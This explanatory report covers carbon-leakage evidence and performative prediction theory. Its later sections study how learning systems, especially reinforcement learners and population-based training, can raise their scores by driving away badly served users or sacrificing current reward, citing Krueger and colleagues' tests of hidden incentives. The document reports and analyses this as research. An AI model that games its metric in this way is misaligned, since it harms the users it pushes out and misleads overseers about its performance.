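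### French factories under the EU scheme

Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, matched French manufacturers regulated by the EU's emissions trading scheme with similar unregulated ones and compared how their emissions changed. They used official records that cover both groups and start before the scheme did. The scheme reduced regulated firms' emissions by about 14% in 2005–07 and 16% in 2008–12.

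The researchers then looked for leakage wherever it might appear. A firm could import the most polluting parts of its product. Regulated firms' imports rose by an estimated 4.5% in 2008–12, which was not statistically significant. Even if the true rise was 18.6%, the top of the range consistent with the data, imports would explain only about a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added (a firm's revenue minus what it spends on materials). That calculation relies on a simple correlation between imports and emissions, which the researchers call naive.

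Regulated firms could also lose business to unregulated competitors, but their value added and employment did not fall significantly. This is only weak evidence against such a loss in the early years. Value added fell by an estimated 5% in 2005–07, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about an eighth. For 2008–12, the estimate was a rise of about 10%, and a fall of more than about 6% is unlikely.

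Finally, a firm could move production from a regulated plant to an unregulated one it also owns. The researchers measured each firm's total emissions, so a shift between its French plants would not have counted as a reduction. The French records don't cover plants abroad, but moving production to them should have reduced value added in France.

The firms seem to have invested in cleaner equipment, such as more efficient boilers, instead of moving production. Spending on production technology that pollutes less rose significantly. In 2009 interviews with managers at 140 French manufacturers, managers at firms in the scheme were more likely than others to report improving their use of heat.

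Colmer and colleagues included only firms they could observe throughout the study, so their results would not show leakage if the scheme drove a manufacturer to close and foreign producers took over its customers. This is less of a worry because regulated firms did not drop out of the sample more often than others. The estimates also depend on how closely the firms are matched. When the researchers kept only the closest matches, which left little more than half the sample, the estimated reduction for 2005–07 was similar, but none of the effects was statistically significant.

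When one firm in the scheme cuts its emissions, it also frees permits that another can buy and use. Both firms are inside the boundary, so this is not leakage, but it means the French results can't show how far emissions fell across the whole system. That depends on how tight the cap was. In April 2006 it emerged that there were more permits than firms needed for 2005–07, and by the end of 2007 permits for those years were almost worthless.

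### Why the studies disagree

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues explain their European result by low prices, and conclude that "modest differences in carbon prices" between countries do not cause leakage. EU permits peaked at over €30 but mostly cost between €8 and €15 after 2008. However, California's price was also low (Bartram and colleagues assume an average of $12 per tonne in their calculations), so a low price does not by itself prevent leakage.

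Moving production was probably cheaper for firms in California. They could shift work to another state without changing currency, crossing a customs border or learning a new legal system, and many of the constrained firms had suitable plants with spare capacity. At $12 a tonne, shifting work to such a plant might pay, while building a new one overseas would not. The finding that emissions moved mostly to nearby states fits this explanation.

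Firms' finances may also matter, since in California only financially constrained firms moved their emissions. Across all firms, the relative fall at California plants was 15%, compared with 28% for constrained firms, and the rise elsewhere was 14% and only marginally significant. A study that doesn't separate the two groups could therefore miss leakage among constrained firms. Large multinationals that publish their emissions are probably better financed than most companies, which could help explain why Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found no evidence of leakage. Separating European firms by how easily they could borrow would test this.

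Free allowances are a less convincing explanation, because both schemes gave them to industry. They also discourage a firm from moving only if it loses them when it produces less. If a plant receives a fixed number each year whatever it produces, the firm can move production away and sell the allowances it no longer needs. Free allowances did not cover all of firms' emissions in California, where Bartram and colleagues estimate that constrained firms with high-emission plants had to spend about $20 million on additional allowances, equivalent to 9% of the average firm's tax bill.

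The European results come from 2014 or earlier, and the EU has since tightened its cap, so they are weak evidence about leakage at higher prices. They also come from a period when manufacturers generally received free allowances, which the EU has now begun to withdraw in some industries.

### The EU's border charge

The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is meant to replace those free allowances. It widens the boundary of the trading system to include emissions released abroad in producing the cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity that the EU imports. The importer must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide released, at a price linked to that of EU permits, but can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid in its own country.

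Suppose the cement works in the earlier example is in the EU and moves 50,000 tonnes of output to a plant outside the EU that emits 1.0 tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of cement. Without the border charge, it can ship the cement back and pay nothing for those 50,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. With the full charge, it pays the same price per tonne of carbon dioxide as it would at home, and pays for more tonnes because the new plant is dirtier.

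It is too early to judge from results whether the charge reduces leakage. From October 2023 to the end of 2025, importers only had to report emissions. The charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but under the timetable the EU adopted in 2025, certificates go on sale only in February 2027, and importers have until the end of September 2027 to account for their 2026 imports. The charge also starts small because the EU deducts an amount for the free allowances that European producers still receive, which it is phasing out by 2034.

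The wider boundary still has gaps. A European producer that exports cement competes with foreign producers who may pay nothing for their emissions, and the charge doesn't help the exporter because it applies only to imports. A manufacturer can also avoid the charge by importing a finished machine instead of the steel to make it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the charge to about 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium, to make this harder.

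Foreign producers can also choose which goods to send. Suppose a steel company has one clean plant and one dirty plant, and sells half its output in Europe. If it supplies Europe only from the clean plant and everyone else from the dirty one, the emissions counted at the EU border fall, even though both plants run as before. Economists call this form of selection *resource shuffling*.

### Moving computing to cleaner grids

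Computing is much easier to move than cement production. A company with data centres in several regions can run non-urgent tasks, such as processing stored videos, wherever electricity is cleanest at the time. Google began shifting some of its computing to different hours of the day in 2020 and to different locations in 2021. This practice, called *carbon-aware computing*, is meant to reduce total emissions, but whether it does depends on which emission rate the company uses to choose the location.

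A grid's *average emission rate* is its total emissions divided by all the electricity it produces. Its *marginal emission rate* is how much emissions rise when demand rises by one unit. The two can be very different because nuclear plants and wind farms usually produce all they can already, so a gas or coal plant often has to supply the extra power.

Suppose region A has an average rate of 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and a gas plant with the same rate meets any extra demand. Region B gets most of its power from nuclear and wind, so its average is only 0.1, but its extra demand falls on a coal plant that emits 0.9. A company moves a task that needs 100 megawatt-hours from A to B:

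| Rate used | Emissions avoided in A | Emissions added in B | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 40 tonnes | 10 tonnes | −30 tonnes |
| Marginal | 40 tonnes | 90 tonnes | +50 tonnes |

The gas plant in A burns less and the coal plant in B burns more, so emissions rise by 50 tonnes. The leakage rate for region A is 225%. If the company calculates its footprint from average rates, as is common, it will report a reduction of 30 tonnes.

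Moving the task can also save more than the average rates suggest. On a windy night, region B may have more wind power than it can use and be switching turbines off. Its marginal rate is then close to zero, so moving the task there saves nearly all of the 40 tonnes.

Marginal rates are harder to use because nobody can observe them directly. An analyst must estimate which power station would have run if demand had been slightly different, and the answer can change from hour to hour. Marginal rates also describe only the short run. If a company moves a large load to region B permanently, energy firms may build new power stations to supply it, and the effect on emissions depends on whether those are wind farms or gas plants.

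If both regions' power stations belong to the same emissions trading system and its cap is binding, the coal plant in B has to obtain permits for its additional 90 tonnes, which leaves fewer for everyone else. Total emissions under the cap may then be the same whichever region runs the task.

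## What does the theory of performative prediction say about who stays and who leaves?

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt set out the framework of performative prediction in 2020. Its mathematics doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it covers both the surgeon who deliberately turns patients away and the voice assistant that loses non-native speakers without anyone intending it.

### Stable models and optimal models

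Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data distribution that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a case z. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

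Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The same formulas can describe a lender, as in this example with invented figures. Half the applicants have steady jobs. Before the lender uses a model, 70% of applicants with steady jobs and 30% of the others repay their loans. The lender then offers cheaper loans to people with a high predicted chance of repaying and more expensive loans to the rest. The cheaper loans raise a person's actual chance of repaying, and the more expensive ones lower it, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%.

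A model trained on the old records predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30%. Once the lender uses it, the actual rates become 74% and 26%. After retraining, the model predicts 74% and 26%, and the actual rates move to 74.8% and 25.2%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual rates both settle at 75% and 25%.

This last model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data it produces. Retraining therefore leaves it unchanged. But another model has a lower performative risk:

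| Model | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old records | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.183 |

The *performatively optimal* model has the lowest risk once its influence on outcomes is counted. In this example, its predictions are nearly seven percentage points too extreme, so they match applicants' actual repayment rates less closely than the stable model's do. Its average error is still lower because its exaggerated predictions make outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Some of this gain comes from charging people without steady jobs so much that fewer of them repay.

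Anyone with current data can test whether a model is stable by retraining it and checking whether it changes, but testing whether it is optimal requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data collected under a stable model give no reason to change it, even if a better one exists.

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if three conditions hold. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upward at least at some minimum rate γ as the parameters move away from their best values. The slope of the loss must change smoothly with the data, at a rate no greater than β. And the population must not overreact. If a change of one unit in the parameters can move the data distribution by at most ε, retraining converges to a single stable model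 whenever

ε < γ ÷ β.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ ÷ γ. In the lender example, this factor is one fifth, so the error in the first group's prediction shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together, so a lender that only retrains would not lose much by ignoring its own influence.

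### Learning and steering

A small change in θ affects the performative risk in two ways, because θ determines both the predictions and the data. If p_θ(z) is the probability density of case z under D(θ), the gradient of the risk is

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log p_θ(z)],

with both averages taken over D(θ). The gradient shows how the risk rises as the parameters change, so a developer lowers the risk by moving the parameters the opposite way. The first term concerns how well the model fits the present population. The second concerns how the population moves. It weights each kind of case by its loss, so moving against it makes cases with a high loss rarer.

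Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first route *learning* and the second *steering*. They describe a switch from a current model φ to a new model θ, writing Risk(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first part is the new model's loss on today's data, and the bracket is the change in that loss once the data respond. For a very small switch, the two terms of the gradient give the rates at which these parts change. At the lender's stable model, the first term is zero but the second is not, because more extreme predictions would still reduce the average error. Ordinary retraining leaves out the second term, so it stops at this model.

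Steering is broader than a change in who is counted. The lender had the same applicants throughout, and the interest rates changed how likely they were to repay. To isolate departures, one can hold each group's data fixed and let only the groups' shares respond to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a distribution map of this type, which researchers built to study fairness between groups. If w is a group's share and L its average loss, the gradient becomes

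∇PR(θ) = Σ w∇L + Σ L∇w.

The two sums correspond to the within-case and composition effects in Kitagawa's formula, except that the shares now depend on the model. With only two groups, A and B, the second sum equals (L of B − L of A) × ∇(share of B). If the model serves B worse than A, any change that drives B users away lowers the average loss through this term. The worse B is already served relative to A, the more this term lowers the average when a given number of B users leave.

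A developer can't calculate the steering term from the data that one model produces, because those data do not show how the shares would respond to a different model. The developer has to know the distribution map or deploy several models and compare the results. (Performative reinforcement learning extends the framework to agents whose policy changes the environment they act in.)

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move its users. *Performative Power* (2022), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, defines a firm's *performative power* as the largest average change in users' data that the firm could cause by changing its model. Under certain conditions, steering can improve the firm's results, beyond what it achieves by fitting its current data, by at most a constant times this number, so a firm with no power can improve only by learning from its data. In the simple market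 that *Performative Power* analyses, a monopolist has the most power, because users who have no alternative will make an effort to change their data to suit its model. Two firms with interchangeable services have none, because users would switch instead. But switching changes which users each firm measures, so even a firm that can't make anyone adapt to its model may report a better average after badly served users leave.

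### When badly served users leave

In Perdomo's distribution map, the same model always leads to the same data, whichever models came before it. This describes departures poorly, because users who quit a service don't all return when it restores an earlier model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the next population depend on the present one as well as on the model.

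Retraining can fail to settle when the next outcome depends on the current outcome as well as the prediction. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the next outcome is ε times the current outcome, plus ε times the prediction, plus 1. A retrained model predicts the current outcome, so each outcome is 2ε times the previous one, plus 1. If ε is 0.4, the outcomes approach 5. If ε is 0.6, they grow without limit, but they would approach 2.5 if the current-outcome term were removed.

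Hashimoto and colleagues had already used a population with memory to study departures in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). For each group of users,

users next round = users this round × retention rate + newcomers.

A group's retention rate falls as its average loss rises, and the service retrains its model each round on its current users. Hashimoto and colleagues show that a model can start out treating groups about equally and become unfair over time, because a smaller group has less influence on the next model, so it gets worse predictions and shrinks further.

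People's reasons for staying depend on the service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) gives the example of speaker verification, where users stay if the system identifies them correctly. Loan applicants may stay if the lender approves them, whether or not the decision was accurate.

In an invented example, a service has 100 users, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. The correct prediction is 0 for everyone in A and 1 for everyone in B, but the model can't tell the groups apart, so it makes a single prediction for all users. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, which equals B's share of the users. After each round, each group loses a fraction of its users equal to its squared error, nobody new joins, and the service retrains on those who remain.

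| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Prediction | Squared error for A | Squared error for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 50 | 26 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 45 | 14 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.184 |

In two rounds, the average loss falls by almost a quarter, B's share drops from 40% to 34% and then 24%, and the number of users falls from 100 to 59. If the process continues, about 41 users are left by the sixth round, nearly all of them in A, and the average loss is close to zero. But the model is getting worse for the original 100 people. Its average loss over all of them, including those who left, would be 0.265 in the third round and about 0.40 in the sixth.

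Nobody intended this outcome. In every round, the service chose the best prediction for its current users without considering who would leave. About three-quarters of the first drop in the loss comes directly from the departures. The rest comes from refitting the model to the remaining users, which improves predictions for A and worsens them for B.

A service that did aim at a lower loss could speed up the process. If it predicted 0.30 in the first round instead of 0.40, its loss in that round would be slightly higher, at 0.250, but almost half of B would leave. The loss in the second round would then be 0.198 instead of 0.223. A learner therefore has a reason to serve B worse than it needs to only if it optimizes for later rounds.

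The falling number of users is a warning sign, but newcomers can hide it. Suppose 12 people from A and eight from B join after every round, the same 60/40 mix as at the start. By the fifth round the service has 98 users, almost as many as it began with, and its average loss has fallen from 0.240 to 0.142. Yet B now makes up only 17% of users, because its members keep leaving while those of A stay.

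Comparing the groups may not reveal the problem either if one of them has already left. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models how the groups' shares of the population change over time, with better-served groups growing at the expense of the others. It defines equal accuracy over the groups currently present, so a service that has driven out everyone in B satisfies the definition because only A remains.

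If the example started with exactly 50 users in each group, both would leave at the same rate and the shares would never change, but a split of 51 to 49 is enough for the larger group to start taking over. If the model's inputs included each user's group, it could predict 0 for A and 1 for B, and nobody would have a reason to leave. The danger is greatest when one model has to compromise between groups that need different predictions.

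Brown and colleagues proved that retraining ends up near an optimal model under certain conditions, but their guarantee doesn't cover this example. It requires any two starting populations to become more alike over time if the service keeps the same model. Here, a population entirely from B would stay that way, while one with even a few users from A would drift towards being all A.

### When users can choose another service

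People who give up on one service often switch to a competitor. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies several services at once. Each group of users shifts towards the services with the lowest loss for them, and each service updates its model to reduce the average loss over its current users.

Suppose the users in the earlier example can choose between two services, one predicting 0.3 for everyone and the other 0.5. The first is more accurate for A and the second for B, so the groups start to separate. As A gathers at the first service, retraining moves its prediction towards 0, which attracts more of A. The second service's prediction moves towards 1 in the same way. In the end all 100 people get accurate predictions, whereas a single service kept only 41 of them.

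Dean and colleagues show that this kind of split is typical. An outcome is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, and in a stable outcome each group uses only one service. A group can remain divided between two services only if both are already ideal for it, and a slight change in the groups' needs would upset that balance. The outcome with the lowest total loss across all users can also be stable.

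The proof uses the total loss over all groups and services. This total never rises, because it falls or stays the same both when users move to a service that suits them better and when a service improves its model for its current users. The total covers everyone, wherever they go, so it works like the loss of a fixed cohort. A service can't lower it by getting rid of people, though it can lower its own average that way. In the simulations, the averages of single services and single groups sometimes rose and sometimes fell, even as the total went steadily down.

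The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that people who leave one service go to another. Dean and colleagues allow for people who give up altogether by adding a "null learner", a dummy service that never changes. The total loss then depends on the loss the analyst assigns to having no service. If the analyst sets that loss too low, driving people away will look like an improvement.

In the model, users choose their service and no service can refuse them, so the result does not apply to a surgeon who declines patients or a transplant centre that takes people off its list. Services improve their models for the users they have, without planning to attract some groups or discourage others. Each group's size and needs stay fixed, its loss is a convex function of the parameters of a service's model, and there are no more services than groups. The proofs assume that services know their users'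 data exactly, though the main patterns also appeared in simulations with random noise.

Even when all this holds, the market can get stuck in a poor arrangement. In an example adapted from the study, three groups need predictions of 0, 1 and 3 and make up 40%, 40% and 20% of users. With two services, the total loss is lowest, at 0.20, when the first two groups share one service and the third uses the other. But if the first group has a service to itself and the other two share, the total loss is 0.53, and no group would gain by switching. Dean and colleagues show that the gap between a stable outcome and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

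Like any cohort's total, the total loss across users can hide losses for a small group. In a simulation with 50 groups, the researchers repeatedly split one service into two and let the users rearrange themselves. The total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off.

The researchers also ran a simulation based on 2018 census data for California. Three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, whose shares of the population ranged from 1.2% to 61%. The groups began almost evenly spread across the services and ended up separated. The commuting data were real but the switching was simulated, so the result shows that real differences between groups can be large enough to cause a split, but not that people would switch this way. Such a split may give each group better predictions, but it also segregates the groups, so it may not be welcome.

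### When the outside world changes too

A population can change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a hospital whose patients are getting older because the whole population is. This is an external shift. If the hospital's triage software changes which patients come to it, the shift is internal.

Most of the theory considered only internal shifts until recently. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two by writing the data distribution in round t as

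(1 − α) × D(θ) + α × P,

where D(θ) is the part that responds to the model and P is the part that doesn't. Both P and its weight α can change from round to round. If α is 0.5 and P always has 40% of its users in group B, B's share can never fall below 20%, however badly the model serves it.

Lee and Zrnic found that the external part makes retraining easier to stabilise. The condition for convergence becomes ε < γ ÷ ((1 − α)β), where α is the smallest weight on the external part in any round. If at least half the data are external, the responsive part can be up to twice as sensitive to the model before the guarantee fails. However, the stable model may itself keep moving as P changes, leaving retraining a step behind. The total extra loss from this lag depends on how far the stable model moves over time.

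They tested this on credit records for 30,000 people, simulating how applicants would change their details to look more creditworthy. A larger external share reduced the extra loss when the external part stayed the same throughout, but increased the loss when the external part jumped at random. Simply retraining on the latest data therefore works well if the outside world changes slowly and badly if it changes quickly and unpredictably.

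The formula doesn't fully describe a service that loses users. Lee and Zrnic treat α as given, but when a service drives people away, newcomers make up a larger share of the remaining users, so α depends on the model. Their method also doesn't need to distinguish internal shifts from external ones, because the service retrains on the combined data either way. To learn why group B is shrinking, a regulator would still need to separate the two with a comparison like the one Dranove and colleagues made with other states.

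*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies lenders and others who see outcomes only for the people they accept. It shows that retraining on these cases alone can skew the results and undermine the guarantee of reaching a stable model. Perdomo's original result assumes that the lender learns everyone's outcome.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model trained on an app's current users will work for all its potential users when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, current users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on its own data but fails elsewhere. Using German employment records from 1975 to 2017, the researchers studied a model that helps decide which unemployed people receive training.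 As more people were assigned to training, the theory allowed a larger gap between the model's error on its sample and its error in the population. This means that when a model changes people's lives more, we can learn less from its data about everyone else. The theory only limits how large the gap can be, and the actual gap may be much smaller.

All these results depend on how people respond to a model, and there is little direct evidence about that. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has measured a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the population after each one. Such a study would be expensive, and possibly unethical if it meant deliberately giving some people a worse model. It would also cover only the models it deployed. Researchers instead use invented populations, or add a simulated response to real data, as Lee and Zrnic did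 with the credit records.

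## Which learning algorithms find this way of raising their score?

The service in the earlier example lost nearly all of group B just by retraining on whoever was left. It could have lowered its later losses further by deliberately predicting worse for B in the first round, though this would have slightly raised its loss in that round. Ordinary retraining gives it no incentive to accept that increase, but other ways of training do.

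### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a program learns. An incentive is *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would take up the behaviour more often than chance would explain, and *hidden* if not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

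The program that predicts clicks on news articles has an incentive to drive readers away if some types of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive can stay hidden if the program's training takes no account of who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the program may not pursue it, because working out which articles drive people away may be too hard, or improving the predictions may be an easier way to raise the score.

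A program's good behaviour may therefore end for different reasons. If the program only lacks the ability to pursue a revealed incentive, a larger model or more training could change its behaviour. If the incentive is hidden, more capacity alone won't reveal it, but a new training method might, even if the score stays the same. Krueger and colleagues compare a hidden incentive to the incentive to memorize the answers to a test. Memorizing them would always raise a program's score, but developers hide that incentive by keeping the test data out of training, and a leak of the data would reveal it.

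The behaviour can still happen by accident when the incentive for it is hidden. For example, Group B left a service even though the service had no revealed incentive to lose that group.

### Why the training method matters

In ordinary supervised training, an algorithm measures the model's loss on a batch of cases and adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the loss on those same cases. If a bad prediction makes a user leave, later batches may have a lower loss, but no update credits the prediction for that, because the updates leave out the steering term. If the data come from a fixed archive, the incentive is absent, because predictions can't change the archive. The incentive can appear once the model is in use and keeps training on data from its own users.

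Reinforcement learning gives earlier actions credit for later rewards. Researchers usually describe the agent's task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For the tutoring program, the state could include which pupils are still enrolled. When a weak pupil drops out, the program enters a state with a higher average mark, and the algorithm makes the actions that led there more likely.

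Reinforcement learning algorithms are supposed to raise their score by changing the situations they face. A chess program, for example, should steer the game towards positions that it can win. The mathematics is the same when an algorithm steers towards a class with fewer weak pupils.

### When driving out a hard case pays

How much an agent values later rewards depends on its *discount factor*, γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward k steps in the future counts for γᵏ times as much as the same reward now. Suppose that driving out a hard case costs the agent c now and raises its reward by b in every later step. The later gains are worth

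γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb ÷ (1 − γ),

so driving the case out pays when γb ÷ (1 − γ) is greater than c. With b = 0.05, the most an agent should be willing to pay is:

| Discount factor γ | Value of all the later gains |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 4.95 |

A learner with γ = 0 is a *myopic learner*, and the sacrifice is never worthwhile for it. For any other agent, the condition is equivalent to γ > c ÷ (b + c). If exercises that drive out a weak pupil lower this term's average by 0.2 and raise every later average by 0.05, they are worthwhile for an agent with γ above 0.8.

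The required discount factor can be much lower. In the earlier example with groups A and B, predicting 0.30 instead of 0.40 raised the first round's loss by 0.01 and lowered the second round's by about 0.025. Predicting 0.30 is therefore worthwhile for any γ above about 0.4, even if the agent ignores every round after the second.

Newcomers weaken the incentive. Suppose each later step brings a one-in-five chance that a new hard case permanently replaces the old one. With γ = 0.9 and b = 0.05, the later gains then total only 0.16 instead of 0.45, so they no longer make up for a sacrifice of 0.2.

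The formula also assumes that the reward rises when a hard case leaves, as an average does. If the reward is a total, such as the number of pupils who pass, it falls when a pupil who might have passed leaves. A high discount factor then gives the agent more reason to keep that pupil.

Even when an agent could raise its total reward by sacrificing immediate reward to drive out hard cases, it may not learn to do so. It has to drive out some hard cases while exploring, and the later gain has to stand out from the ordinary variation in its rewards.

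### Two small tests of myopic learners

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners that were meant to be myopic would give up performance now for a better situation later. They used tiny artificial problems with no users, so a learner could easily pursue any incentive its training revealed. The results show how a training method can reveal an incentive, but they are little evidence of how often this happens in large modern systems.

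In one test, a program predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the other number's variance from the next one. The program fails the test if it increases its current error to reduce the next one.

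In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it cannot observe:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it increases the total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the agent should defect every time. Cooperation counts as failure in this test because the agent is accepting a lower reward now to improve its future situation.

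With standard training methods, learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an *outer loop*, a second process that selects among learners while they train. Their main version, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed. Failures were also more common when T was small. A large population is more likely to include a learner that happens to make the sacrifice and does unusually well, and frequent selection gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

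One reason for the failures is that the outer loop can optimize over a longer period than the learners do. It ranked agents by their reward at the end of each interval, which is higher for an agent that cooperated one step earlier. To test this explanation, the researchers instead used an outer loop that maximized total reward over the last T steps. With this loop, agents learned to cooperate only when T was greater than one.

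But population-based training caused failures even when T was one, so a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also responds to a misleading correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a higher reward than an agent that keeps defecting. The outer loop then copies the cooperating agent, even though cooperating now lowered its reward.

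The same correlation misled some agents that had no outer loop. These agents used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually chooses the one with the higher estimate. With γ at zero, the estimate was just the average reward that had followed the action. Because an agent mostly repeated its last move, most of its defections followed another defection and earned −0.5, while most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the two estimates stayed about equal and the agent mostly cooperated. This happened only when the researchers chose the starting conditions to favour it; otherwise the agents always learned to defect.

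A program that deals with people could make a similar mistake, though these experiments didn't test that. Suppose a myopic tutoring program uses hard exercises for several terms and easy ones for several more, then compares the average marks. From the second hard term on, weak pupils have already left because of the earlier exercises. The hard exercises may therefore appear to produce better marks, even though the program gives no weight to the future.

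### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which runs several agents in separate copies of the same environment and moves each one to a different copy after every step. If an agent cooperates, the next agent to occupy that copy gets the benefit. Because the outer loop compares agents with each other, helping another agent lowers the helper's relative performance, so selection stops favouring cooperation.

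Context swapping reduced failures almost to the level without an outer loop in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also kept all the Q-learning agents from settling into mostly cooperating.

### The simulated news recommender

The researchers then built a simulation closer to a real service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, and the program predicts what that type of reader will click on and puts one article at the top of the page. Readers of that type then return more or less often, depending on how much they like the article. Seeing an article also increases their interest in similar ones.

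The readership typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built this kind of shift into the simulation, so it is not evidence that real readers would behave this way. They tested whether an outer loop would make the shift faster or larger. With the outer loop, both the readership and readers' interests changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The program's accuracy also rose faster.

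Programs trained with the outer loop might have changed their readership sooner only because they learned faster, so the researchers compared programs at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, programs with the outer loop changed their readership more, which suggests that they were responding to an incentive that ordinary training had left hidden. At low accuracy they changed it less, perhaps because only fairly strong programs could exploit the incentive. The results held for a range of settings as long as the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests.

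Context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce the shift in this simulation. The copies began with the same readers, but their readerships soon diverged, so swapping kept giving each program an audience that needed different predictions. Without an outer loop, swapping mainly hampered learning. Real services would probably have the same problem, because no two groups of users stay identical once different models have served them.

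### When the policy changes the environment

An agent with a high discount factor can still miss the effects of a departure if those effects fall outside the episodes it learns from. For example, a tutoring program might treat each lesson as a separate episode, while pupils decide between lessons whether to come back. The program's policy then affects which pupils it will teach next, but no episode includes that effect.

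*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced a framework for such cases, in which both the rewards and the probabilities of moving between states depend on the policy in use. One of its examples is a recommender system that changes its users' demographics. The paper defines stable and optimal policies in the same way as stable and optimal models, with reward in place of loss.

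A small example based on theirs shows the difference. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions a and b. If it chooses a with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for a and 0.5 + 0.2θ for b. The optimal policy is to choose a a quarter of the time, which gives rewards of 0.45 for a and 0.55 for b, and an average of 0.525. An agent that retrains on these rewards will drop a, because b's reward is higher. But b's reward was higher only because the agent sometimes chose a, so it then falls to 0.5. Always choosing b is stable, meaning that further retraining won't change it.

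Retraining therefore abandons an action that lowers current reward and helps only by changing the environment. By the same reasoning, an agent that only retrains on its latest environment has no incentive to drive out hard cases when doing so would lower its current reward. It can still lose them as a side effect of doing what works best for the cases it has.

### What researchers have proved about retraining

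Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy under two main conditions. A small change in the agent's behaviour must cause only a small change in the environment. The agent must also accept a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions, called regularization, whose strength λ satisfies

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) ÷ (1 − γ)⁴.

S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how strongly the rewards and the transition probabilities respond to the agent.

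With ten states, γ = 0.9 and both sensitivities at 0.01, the formula gives a penalty λ of about two million, which would far outweigh rewards of ordinary size. Raising γ to 0.99 multiplies λ by 10,000. Retraining may settle with a much smaller penalty, because the formula gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. In a simulation where an agent steered towards a goal and others could override its moves, a λ of 1 was enough if the others responded smoothly to its policy. Retraining failed to settle when their responses were too abrupt or the penalty was too weak.

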